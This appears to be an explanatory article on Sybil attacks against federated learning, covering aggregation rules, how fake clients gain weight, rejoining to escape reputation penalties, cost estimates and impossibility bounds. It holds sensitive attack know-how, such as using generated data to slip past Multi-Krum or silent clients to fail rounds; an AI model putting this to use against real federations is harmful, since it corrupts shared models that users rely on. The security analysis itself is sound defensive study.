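# Sybil attacks in federated learning

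## Federated learning and the Sybil attack

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. A coordinator combines the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, a survey by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), reports that Google has since used it in its phone keyboard Gboard, Apple in its voice assistant Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank in predicting risk for reinsurance. In a Sybil attack on such a system, one adversary joins under many identities, and each identity influences what the shared model learns.

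### One training round

The participants are called clients, and the coordinator is called the server. A client may be a phone or a whole hospital. The server keeps the global model, which is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's predictions. The next-word predictor that McMahan and colleagues trained had just under five million parameters.

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a template for a training round. The server picks some of the clients available at the moment. Phones, for example, may need to be charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training neither slows them nor drains their batteries. The server sends the chosen clients the current global model and a training program, which each client runs on its own data. The program takes a small batch of examples,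 measures the error in the model's predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The client then sends back its model update, the difference between its final parameters and those it received. Once enough clients have reported, the server combines their updates, ignoring any that arrive later, and applies the result to the global model. Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

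The formula for combining the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same 2016 paper and which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still list as the most widely used:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{d_k}{D}\,\Delta_k, \qquad D = \sum_{k \in S_t} d_k$$

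Here $w_t$ is the list of parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list after the round. $S_t$ is the set of clients that report in round $t$, and $\sum$ means that the server sums over all of them. $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $d_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ declares, and $D$ is the total that all reporting clients declare. Client $k$'s weight is therefore $d_k/D$, and the weights add up to one.

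Suppose three clients declare 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates to some parameter are +2, 0 and −1, the server changes it by 0.2 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.4. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the clients' finished models instead of their changes, but the result is the same because every client starts the round from the same $w_t$. When all clients declare the same number of examples, the rule becomes a plain average.

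The server trusts the example count $d_k$ that each client reports and has no data to check it against. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) note in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a client can raise its weight by making up examples or copying the ones it has.

### Data that stay put, and differ

A phone contains its owner's photographs and everything the owner types, including passwords. McMahan and colleagues wanted to learn from this data without copying it to a data centre. Hospitals and companies may want a joint model when the law or their own confidentiality rules forbid them to share records. An update usually contains far less information than the data behind it, but it can still reveal some of that data. With a simple model that counts words, for example, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore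 add secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

Much of machine learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Data in a federation are non-IID because each client's data reflect one user or one place. Avent and colleagues describe several kinds of differences between clients. People write the same word with different slants and strokes. Photographs of kangaroos come almost entirely from Australia or zoos. In winter, parked cars have snow on them in some parts of the United States but not in others. Two people who type the same opening words may finish the sentence differently. Some clients also hold far more data than others, and the mix of participating clients changes by the hour because phones tend to be charging and idle at night,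 local time.

Federated learning works when clients hold different kinds of data, but it can take many more rounds of training. McMahan and colleagues spread a standard collection of handwritten digits over 100 simulated clients in two ways, once after shuffling and once after sorting by digit, so that most clients had examples of just two digits. With one choice of settings, their model reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the shuffled data and after 229 on the sorted data. The sorted case is deliberately extreme, but honest clients with different data do pull the model in quite different directions, so a server cannot conclude that something is wrong just because an update is unusual.

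### Open and closed federations

Federated learning has two broad types, which Avent and colleagues call "cross-device" (many phones) and "cross-silo" (a few organisations). The typical number of participants differs by orders of magnitude between the two.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other devices, from a million up to ten billion | Organisations such as hospitals or banks, 2 to 100 |
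| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most of them |
| Identity | The server has no identifier by which to address a given client | Each client has a name or identity |
| How often one client takes part | Probably once in the whole training | Round after round |

In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) write that federations of organisations usually have at most a hundred members, while federations of devices can have up to millions. In a closed federation of twelve hospitals, the members know one another and would notice an unknown thirteenth. A federation open to any phone running a certain app has no fixed membership, so unfamiliar clients are normal in every round. Sybils are mainly a problem for open federations. Closed federations are more exposed to an existing member being corrupted, because one client among ten controls a tenth of an unweighted average, whereas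 one phone among a thousand in a round controls a thousandth.

### The attack and its name

The Sybil attack is older than federated learning and comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files and do computations for one another without a central operator. These networks guard against broken or hostile machines by keeping copies of a file on several computers. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* that this protection disappears if those computers are really one computer under several names. He defined the attack as the forging of multiple identities, and argued that without a central authority to verify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, which refers to *Sybil*, a 1973 book by Flora Rheta Schreiber about a woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed multiple personalities.

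In 2018, Fung and colleagues extended the definition of a Sybil attack to federated learning, where an adversary gains influence over the shared model by joining under several aliases that work together. People usually picture one person with a script that registers a few hundred accounts and answers the server on behalf of each.

Not every malicious client is a Sybil. An adversary may instead take over real users' phones, for instance with malware. These compromised clients have real data and perhaps a long record of honest updates, and the adversary has to break into each one separately. A Sybil is a fake client with no real participant behind it, and creating one takes about as much effort as opening an account. Authors do not always distinguish the two. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) refers to malicious devices under the control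 of a single adversary, which equally fits a network of hijacked phones.

Whether a published attack uses fake or compromised clients affects how seriously to take it. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, objected that earlier attacks on the model assumed control of a large fraction of the genuine clients, which is unrealistic when there are millions of them, and they designed an attack that uses only fake clients. These clients need very little, because the server sends them the current global model at the start of each round and they can return any numbers the attacker chooses. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) uses *MPAF* as its main example of injecting fake clients, which it places at the end of a spectrum of attacks where the adversary needs the least knowledge and ability.

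Adversaries also differ in what they want from the model. A targeted attack makes the model wrong on chosen inputs and leaves it accurate on the rest. For example, a spammer might want a shared spam filter to let through any message that contains a certain phrase but keep catching other spam, because users would notice and replace a filter that failed on everything. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A rival of a keyboard maker might want to make the keyboard's next-word suggestions useless to everyone. Researchers usually measure a targeted attack by its attack rate, the share of targeted test inputs that the trained model classifies as the attacker wants, and an untargeted attack by the drop in overall accuracy. Avent and colleagues caution that the two categories overlap. An attack that ruins the model for all but a small group of users resembles a targeted one,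 and an attack on a feature that occurs in every test input is in effect untargeted.

### How many votes

Suppose that all clients have equal weight, and that an adversary adds $m$ Sybils to a federation of $n$ honest clients. The Sybils' part of the average, the Sybil share, is then

$$\text{Sybil share} = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

An adversary who adds five Sybils to ten honest clients controls 5 of the 15 clients, or a third. To control half, the adversary needs as many Sybils as there are honest clients.

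Some papers use a similar name for a different figure, the number of fake clients divided by the number of honest ones, $m/n$. They describe 100 fake clients added to 1,000 real ones as "10%", although the fakes' share of the average is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. A ratio $r$ of this kind converts to a share of $r/(1+r)$. The two figures are nearly equal at 1% but differ widely at higher values, where "50% fake clients" means that a third of the participants are fake and "100%" means that half are.

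The adversary's share of clients stays the same on average when the server picks only some clients for each round. For example, if a federation has a million honest phones and 10,000 Sybils, a round of 1,000 clients includes about ten Sybils on average, so the adversary takes part in practically every round. With a single phone, the adversary would wait about a thousand rounds on average to be picked once.

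The proportion of clients that are Sybils can understate the adversary's influence when few honest clients hold data relevant to the attack. In a demonstration by Fung and colleagues, ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, so only one had any 1s. Two Sybils with mislabelled 1s made up a sixth of the participants but two thirds of those with images of 1s.

FedAvg itself restricts neither the amount of data a client declares nor the size of its update. If ten honest clients hold 600 examples each, a lone attacker who declares 3,000 gets the same one-third weight in the average as five Sybils who declare 600 each. An attacker can also multiply its update by ten to contribute ten times as much to the average, and Cao and Gong's fake clients do scale up their updates. A server can prevent both by giving every client the same weight and scaling oversized updates down to a fixed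 length. The attacker's obvious remaining move is to add clients, so the server still has to know how many distinct clients it is dealing with.

Avent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that detecting Sybil attacks may be much more difficult in federated learning because the server cannot view client data. The server still receives updates, often from the same accounts over many rounds, and can set conditions for joining, but it is unclear whether this is enough to tell ten clients from one client with ten accounts.

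## How one attacker becomes many clients, and what joining and leaving adds

Each extra account lets an adversary add another update to the average, gives it another chance of being selected for a round, and lets it declare another amount of training data. These effects multiply, so the share of clients that are Sybils can badly understate the adversary's influence.

### Three levers

The larger the adversary's share of the average, the more Sybils it needs to gain each additional percentage point. If all clients have equal weight and 1,000 are honest, the adversary needs about 111 Sybils to control 10% of the average. Going from 10% to 20% takes another 139, and going from 40% to 50% takes 333.

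Those votes count only in rounds for which the server picks the adversary's clients. If Sybils make up a share $s$ of the available clients and the server picks $k$ clients at random, then

$$P(\text{at least one Sybil in the round}) = 1-(1-s)^k$$

The formula treats the picks as independent, which is accurate when the federation is much larger than the round. If the adversary has a 0.01% share and each round has 100 clients, the chance that a round includes an attacker is $1 - 0.9999^{100}$, or about 1%. Training on phones usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, so the adversary would appear in roughly 5 to 100 of them. With 5,000 clients per round, at the top of the usual range, 39% of rounds would include an attacker. A lone attacker in a round of 100 has 1% of that round's average, a hundred times its share of the federation, so its influence is concentrated in the few rounds that include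 it.

At high shares, sampling also produces rounds in which Sybils outnumber honest clients although they are a minority overall. This matters because many defences side with the majority of the updates they receive. The chance of a strict majority is

$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{j>k/2} \binom{k}{j}\, s^j (1-s)^{k-j}$$

where $\binom{k}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ clients out of $k$. With a 40% share and ten clients per round, the adversary needs at least six of the ten places and gets them in about 17% of rounds. In another 20% the two sides tie. If the server picks 100 clients instead, Sybils have a majority in only about 2% of rounds.

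In both formulas, $s$ is the share among clients available at that moment. This can be much higher than the share of all members, because honest phones are available only part of the time and a Sybil can be available all day. The earlier federation had a million honest phones and 10,000 Sybils. If a tenth of the phones and all of the Sybils are available at any time, the Sybils are 1% of the members but 9% of the clients from which the server picks. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tests this kind of advantage in an experiment where the server is more likely to pick malicious clients than honest ones. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, the model's recall on the attacked class (the proportion of that class it recognised) fell by more than 20%.

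In *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021), Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq measured how much an attacker gains from the extra chances of selection that Sybil identities provide. They simulated morning traffic in downtown Toronto, with a roadside unit as the server and passing cars as clients that together trained a model to predict the average speed on a stretch of road. The roadside unit used every car on the stretch when there were ten or fewer and otherwise picked ten at random. One malicious car that sent random parameters raised the prediction error by about 0.115 km/h in light traffic but only 0.025 km/h in dense traffic, where the roadside unit often did not select it. When the car used several identities, the error rose by 0.22 km/h in light traffic and 0.045 km/h in dense traffic. These increases are too small to matter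 for traffic management, but the extra identities nearly doubled the damage in both conditions.

Road capacity limits this attack. Al Mallah and colleagues point out that an adversary who claims more identities than a lane can hold risks setting off an intrusion alarm. A phone app has no such physical limit on its number of users.

The third lever is the amount of data a client declares. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls misreporting it a "weight attack". A client can inflate its count, or it can declare an ordinary amount when it has very little data. The second lie is easy for Sybils, which may have no data at all, because the figure they declare looks like everyone else's. The server can limit the first by capping the amount of data it credits to any client. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing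 Board*, recommend a limit on each client's dataset as an effective, low-overhead defence against attackers who train on large amounts of mislabelled data.

In the example of the million phones, if the cap lets each Sybil declare five times as much data as the average honest client, the 10,000 Sybils carry as much weight as 50,000 honest clients. With 100,000 honest phones available at the time, the Sybils make up about a third of the weight in the average, although they are only 1% of the members.

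Extra identities give an adversary little new information. Fung and colleagues observe in their 2020 paper that however many Sybils an adversary runs, they all receive the same snapshot of the global model and never see an honest client's update. Extra Sybils help slightly when the server samples clients, because the adversary sees the current model only in rounds that include one of its clients. With 100 clients sampled per round, it needs to control about 0.7% of all clients to see the model in half of the rounds.

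### Clones, puppets and churners

Fung and colleagues classify Sybils by how they produce their updates, how closely they work together and how long they stay.

| Dimension | Type of Sybil | What the Sybils do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clones | Train on identical copies of one dataset |
| | Act-alikes | Train on different datasets |
| | Clowns | Send invented updates that come from no dataset |
| Coordination | Uncoordinated | Act without communicating |
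| | Swarm | Synchronise from time to time |
| | Puppets | Synchronise in every round |
| Churn | Remainers | Join and stay |
| | Churners | Join, leave and rejoin |

A Sybil has one type from each dimension, which makes 18 possible combinations. The two Sybils with mislabelled images of 1s from the earlier example were uncoordinated remainer clones, which is about the simplest combination. Clones need only one poisoned dataset, but their updates resemble one another, which a server can look for. Act-alikes are less uniform but need more data. Clowns need no data, but their updates may look unlike anything an honest client would send. The car's identities in the Toronto simulation were clowns, since they sent random numbers.

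Coordinated Sybils can divide up the work by agreeing in each round on updates that look unrelated but add up to the change the adversary wants. Uncoordinated Sybils rely on numbers alone. Fung and colleagues found that most published attacks in 2020 used uncoordinated Sybils and that the few coordinated ones only tried to lower the model's overall accuracy.

They also tabulated the combinations against six kinds of attack: untargeted and targeted poisoning, two ways of extracting private data, taking the finished model without contributing to it, and prolonging the training. For churners, they marked all six "Unexplored". No attack or defence at the time made use of churn.

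### Leaving and coming back under a new name

Honest clients often leave. *MimiC* (2023), a method for coping with such losses, describes a round in which one client's battery runs out and another loses its connection. Because phones routinely join and leave, an adversary's clients can do the same without standing out.

The clearest use of churn is to escape a bad record. Some defences reduce a client's influence based on its past behaviour. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server lowers the reputation score of every client in a round that makes the model noticeably worse, and lets scores recover after good rounds. Honest clients that shared a round with an attacker soon recover, but the attacker is repeatedly present in bad rounds, so its score keeps falling and the server rarely picks it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*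 (2026) uses a shorter memory, with the server reducing a flagged client's weight for several rounds. Both methods assume that a client keeps the same account from round to round. A Sybil can therefore escape the penalty by abandoning its account after a bad round and returning under a new name.

Peer-to-peer networks faced the same problem, called "whitewashing", in which a member takes from the network without giving anything back and changes its identity when its reputation drops. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) considers charging for identities or giving newcomers a low starting reputation. Both discourage whitewashers, but a high charge also discourages honest newcomers. As a compromise, the paper proposes lowering the starting reputation when whitewashing seems to increase. The network cannot identify whitewashers, so it estimates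 their number from its own growth, and a surge of honest new members could also cause it to lower the starting reputation.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) applies a low starting reputation to federated learning. New participants start with a reputation of zero, and the system resets any negative reputation to zero, so an attacker gains nothing by rejoining under a new identity. This rule makes sense when members return regularly, but a typical phone takes part about once in the whole training. If the server ignored newcomers, it would ignore most of its honest clients. If it gave them full weight, attackers could escape a bad reputation by rejoining under new identities. Any weight in between would still apply equally to honest newcomers and returning attackers.

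The server could avoid the dilemma if it could recognise a returning device, but some federations deliberately make that difficult. The safety messages that connected cars exchange carry no personal information, so that nobody can trace a vehicle or its driver. Al Mallah and colleagues note that cars can freely join and leave the network and that a malicious car can drive down the same street any number of times. An observer who cannot trace the cars cannot easily tell whether five passes came from one car or several.

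Li and colleagues describe an "on-off" attack that needs only one account. A malicious client behaves honestly until the server trusts it, sends poisoned updates for a while, and then behaves honestly again to regain that trust. This takes time, whereas an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new accounts can attack in every round it joins, provided that new accounts are easy to create.

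### When leaving is itself the attack

Departures can also harm training directly. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a dropout attack in which malicious clients withdraw at critical stages, and they suggest that the server track who drops out and when. The damage depends on the data the missing clients held. *MimiC* shows that if the clients holding certain classes of data disappear, the combined update shifts towards the data of those that remain. *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) reports that in federations without a central server, permanently losing even one client can do significant harm when data are non-IID, whereas the other clients can compensate when data are IID.

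Random departures seem to matter less. *Keep It Simple* (2023) reports that training withstood clients dropping out at random, and that accuracy fell by less than 5% for two of the clients it tested. The decrease varied by site and was smaller when the missing client held little data.

These results are more worrying for compromised clients than for Sybils. A hijacked hospital server may hold the only records of a rare disease, and training loses them if the server withdraws. A Sybil normally has no real data, so the model loses nothing when it leaves.

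Sybils can also disrupt a round by accepting a place and then going silent. Many servers need a minimum number of reports, and the roadside unit in the Toronto simulation abandons a round if too few cars reply in time. Suppose a server picks 1,000 clients, needs 800 reports, and normally loses a tenth of its honest clients. Without Sybils, it would receive about 900 reports. If Sybils make up more than about 11% of those picked and send nothing, the average round fails. A server that plans only for honest dropouts would therefore set its safety margin too low. Shejwalkar and colleagues set dropouts aside on the ground that they affect honest and malicious clients equally. That is true of dropouts caused by flat batteries, but not of clients that choose when to disappear. *Flamingo* (2023), a protocol for secure aggregation, counts malicious dropouts in addition to honest ones.

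No published experiment appears to have tested Sybils that rejoin under new names to escape their records. The closest experiments involve malicious clients that keep their names and take part more often, or honest clients that drop out. Systopia Lab's *ML Security* page at the University of British Columbia lists "malicious node churn" as ongoing work, on the idea that clients which connect and disconnect may make the model worse, but gives no results. The argument that rejoining under a new name defeats a server's records of past behavior follows from how those records work, but nobody seems to have measured how much an attacker gains or how many new accounts it would take.

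### How many malicious clients are realistic

Researchers disagree sharply about the share of a real federation that an adversary could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that most earlier work assumed unrealistically large shares. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker who needed 25% of clients would have to control about 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an adversary who can only tamper with the data on people's devices, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and sends any updates they choose.

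Their argument is mostly about cost. An adversary could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a network of hijacked devices. The adversary would then have to evade security software and keep the code compatible with an app that changes often. At $25 a phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of the phones, but would probably control the server too.

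Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks within their limits against the plain average. With 0.01% of clients sending freely crafted updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they report a fall of ten points in one place and about two in another. They call the plain average "highly robust" on this evidence, which is too favourable given the nine-point loss on Purchase. With simple defences such as scaling down oversized updates, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point at the shares of malicious clients they considered realistic.

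Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to sampling. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, an attacker appears in about one round in 200, and honest clients can repair the model in the other rounds. Cao and Gong object that security depends on the worst case, and that a single attacker picked near the end of training leaves no time for repair. With 100 clients per round and the same 0.01% of clients malicious, the chance that an attacker appears in the last ten rounds is about 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so damage at the end would not show in their figures. Their measure suits a server that keeps earlier versions of the model and has test data to choose the best one.

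The bigger disagreement is about Sybils. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the federation already keeps them out, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before using federated learning. Their 0.01% estimate therefore covers only compromised clients. Cao and Gong reply that fake clients avoid most of the cost, because the adversary runs them on its own machines and doesn't have to evade anyone else's security software. In their experiments with such clients, accuracy fell substantially even under standard defences. The 0.01% figure is therefore reasonable if device checks keep fake clients out, but otherwise the cost of hijacking phones doesn't limit how many clients an attacker can control.

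*Fake or Compromised?*, which shares an author with *Back to the Drawing Board*, matches the two assumptions to different kinds of federation. According to the paper, attackers are likely to compromise real clients in well-protected apps such as Google's keyboard, and to create fake clients on insecure platforms or social networks full of spam accounts. The paper also describes a hybrid adversary, between these two, who might attack a federation of traffic cameras or wi-fi routers. This adversary hijacks a few real clients, uses their data to train a model that generates similar images, and gives those images to many fake clients.

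The cost comparison assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred already runs the target application and has real data. An adversary who wants 100 compromised clients must then buy 10,000 devices, while 100 fake clients need only 100 devices. In the experiment, 1,000 clients with non-IID data trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 for 2,000 rounds, with 25 clients in each round. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when a tenth of all clients were malicious.

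| Aggregation rule | Fakes only ($112) | One hijacked client plus 110 fakes ($111) | Five hijacked clients plus 106 fakes ($500) | 100 hijacked clients ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Scaling down long updates | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The median takes the middle value for each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others. The authors left out FedAvg because a single malicious client can reduce its model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

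Fake clients without any data were the weakest attackers under every aggregation rule, and Multi-Krum nearly stopped them. When a hybrid adversary spent about the same money but also used one hijacked client, Multi-Krum lost 35 points instead of 1.3. With five hijacked clients, the loss was within two points of that caused by an adversary who spent twenty times as much.

Generated images made the attack more damaging because they made the fake clients differ from one another. Under Multi-Krum, the loss was 47.8 points when the fakes used generated images (act-alikes, in Fung and colleagues' terms), but only 6.5 points when they used plain copies of the data from five hijacked clients (clones). The adversary used the variation among its clients' updates to search for a poisoned update that the defence would accept, and near-identical updates left it little variation to use.

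The results depend heavily on the task. On handwritten characters with 3,400 clients, a 10% share of fake clients lowered the median rule's accuracy by 2.5 points, and a 30% share lowered it by less than 10. On CIFAR10, the drop at 30% was about 51 points. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were also given the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not know, so the results for those two rules overstate how well they defend.

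Nobody in this dispute has counted the malicious clients in a running federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues drew their limits from surveys and discussions with experts, and the hundredfold price gap in *Fake or Compromised?* follows from its assumption that one device in a hundred runs the target application. The effect of a federation's size on the price of an attack is more certain. To reach 5%, the smallest share in that paper's experiments, an adversary needs 53 fake clients against 1,000 honest ones and about 53 million against a billion. At a dollar each, that is $53 for a small federation with open sign-up and $53 million for Google's keyboard, excluding any cost of passing device checks.

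## Why the server cannot tell a fake client from an unusual real one

The server receives one long list of numbers from each client. An honest client with unusual data can send exactly the same list as a fake client, so no test of these lists can separate the two in general. Easily created accounts are useful to an adversary partly because the server cannot reliably recognise and drop them.

### Two worlds

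Suppose one phone in a federation training a keyboard model sends an update unlike all the others. The phone might belong to a real person who writes in a dialect that nobody else in the federation uses, or it might be a Sybil training on a few thousand messages that an adversary made up in that dialect. A client's update depends on the global model, the training program and the data. If the invented messages match the real person's, the update is the same in either case, and so is the result of any test on it.

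Watching the client for longer doesn't help, because the Sybil can train on the same messages in every round and respond to each new global model just as a real phone would. The adversary can invent these messages without knowing any real person's, as long as a real person could have written them. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses virtual data because existing Sybil attacks often rely on sharing client data, which it describes as burdensome and impractical where privacy matters.

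A server that cannot tell a Sybil from an unusual honest client cannot always compute the correct average. Suppose ten clients with equal weight each report a value for one parameter. Nine report 0 and one reports 1, and the server must estimate the average over the honest clients. That average is 0.1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the client reporting 1 is a Sybil. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. An answer of 0.1 or 0 is correct in one case and off by 0.1 in the other. An answer of 0.05 minimizes the worst-case error, but it is off by 0.05 in both cases.

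Suppose nine clients report 0, one reports 1, and the server knows that exactly one of the ten is fake. If the fake is the client that reported 1, the honest clients' average is 0. If it is one of the other nine, their average is 1/9, or about 0.111. The server cannot tell which case it is in, so it cannot guarantee an error below half the difference, about 0.056.

The unavoidable error grows with the number of clients that disagree. In the table, the server knows that the number of fake clients is at most the number of clients that reported 1.

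| Clients reporting 1, out of ten | Right answer if all are honest | Right answer if those reporting 1 are fake | Right answer if as many of those reporting 0 are fake | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When five clients report 0 and five report 1, either group might consist entirely of Sybils, and the server cannot tell which. So rules that follow the majority, such as the median and Krum, offer no protection once half of the clients are fake.

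The error also depends on how far the odd report lies from the rest. If the tenth client had reported 50, the right answer would be 5 if the client were real and 0 if it were fake, and the unavoidable error would be 2.5. A server that knew honest reports never exceed 1 could discard the 50. A Sybil can therefore hide only within the range of values that honest clients produce, which is wide when their data are non-IID.

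Finding many similar updates doesn't prove that the clients are fake either. A hundred accounts that send nearly the same unusual update may belong to a hundred Australians with photographs of kangaroos, or to one attacker.

### The argument as a theorem

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) used this reasoning to derive a lower bound on the error of any training method in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They start with a client whose update looks "weird". The server should ignore the update if the client is malicious, but the update provides valuable specialised knowledge if the client is honest and has rare data.

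Their bound uses the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the model's error changes as each parameter changes. At the best possible model, the honest clients' average gradient is zero, so its length measures how far a model still is from the best one. For any training method, there are federations in which the final model $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

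Here $f$ is the average error over the honest clients' data, $\nabla f$ is its gradient, the double bars denote length, and $\delta$ is the malicious share of clients. The quantity $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients differ, as an upper limit on the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average.

The proof constructs two worlds. In the first, every client is honest, but a share $\delta$ of them have data that pull the model towards a different optimum. In the second, the same clients are malicious and respond as if they had those data. Any training method produces the same model in both worlds, although the best model differs. In the example of nine clients against one, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 0.1$, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0025. Its square root is the 0.05 found above.

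Karimireddy and colleagues also give a lower bound on the extra error, $\delta\zeta^2/4\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model. The functions in their proof actually give $\delta\zeta^2/8\mu$, but the bound still grows with $\delta$ and $\zeta$ in the same way. It does not depend on the number of training rounds, so more training cannot remove the error. They also give a training method whose guaranteed error has the same order, so nobody can improve the bound much in general.

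The limit hardly matters when the share of malicious clients is small. The square root of the bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$, which is 0.5% of $\zeta$ when 0.01% of clients are malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for an adversary who breaks into phones. It rises to about 16% of $\zeta$ when 10% of clients are malicious and about 32% at 40%, a share that an adversary can reach only where extra accounts are cheap.

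Karimireddy and colleagues showed that robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different clients held different digits. The plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, while two robust rules, the median and Krum, reached 80.4% and 89.9%. These rules had treated the clients with rare digits as outliers and largely ignored their updates.

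In another experiment, five of 25 clients were malicious and copied the update of one honest client. Since the copies were genuine updates, no test of a single update could reject them. The copying made one client's data count several times over. With non-IID data, accuracy was 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum, compared with 92.7% under the plain average. The same attack did little harm when the data were IID. An adversary with one real phone could get a similar effect by training on its data under five accounts.

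The bound describes the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues identify a condition under which training avoids it. A model with far more parameters than it needs can often fit every honest client's data at once. The honest clients then increasingly agree as training goes on, and an adversary who keeps pulling in another direction stands out. Under this assumption, they prove that training reaches the best model if the malicious share is small enough. The result concerns overall accuracy and offers less protection against a targeted attack on inputs that no honest client holds, because such a large model may fit both the honest and the poisoned data.

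Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found that varied data can also lower the share at which defence becomes impossible. Earlier theory put a fixed ceiling on how much honest clients disagree, which fails even for simple tasks such as least-squares regression (fitting a line to points). Allouah and colleagues let the disagreement grow as the model moves away from the best one, at a rate $B$. They proved that no method can give a meaningful guarantee once the malicious share reaches

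$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The limit is one half if $B$ is 0 and one third if $B$ is 1, so an adversary facing 1,000 honest clients would need 1,000 Sybils in the first case and 500 in the second. Like the bound by Karimireddy and colleagues, this limit applies to the hardest federations. A robust training method still succeeded in a regression test with seven honest and three malicious clients, where each honest client held a single data point.

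### What secure aggregation hides

The two-worlds argument applies even to a server that can read every update. Many federations prevent this with secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Google designed for phones.

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the following example, three clients, A, B and C, each have a one-number update, and all sums wrap around at 100, as hours do on a clock. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 71, and B and C share 60.

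| Client | True update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +71 | 16 |
| B | 12 | −40 +60 | 32 |
| C | 8 | −71 −60 | 77 |
| Sum | 25 | 0 | 125, which wraps to 25 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the right total. A single masked update is indistinguishable from a random number, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) points out. Suppose B and C are clones and both have the update 12. B still sends 32, but C sends 81. The server cannot tell from these numbers that the two updates are identical.

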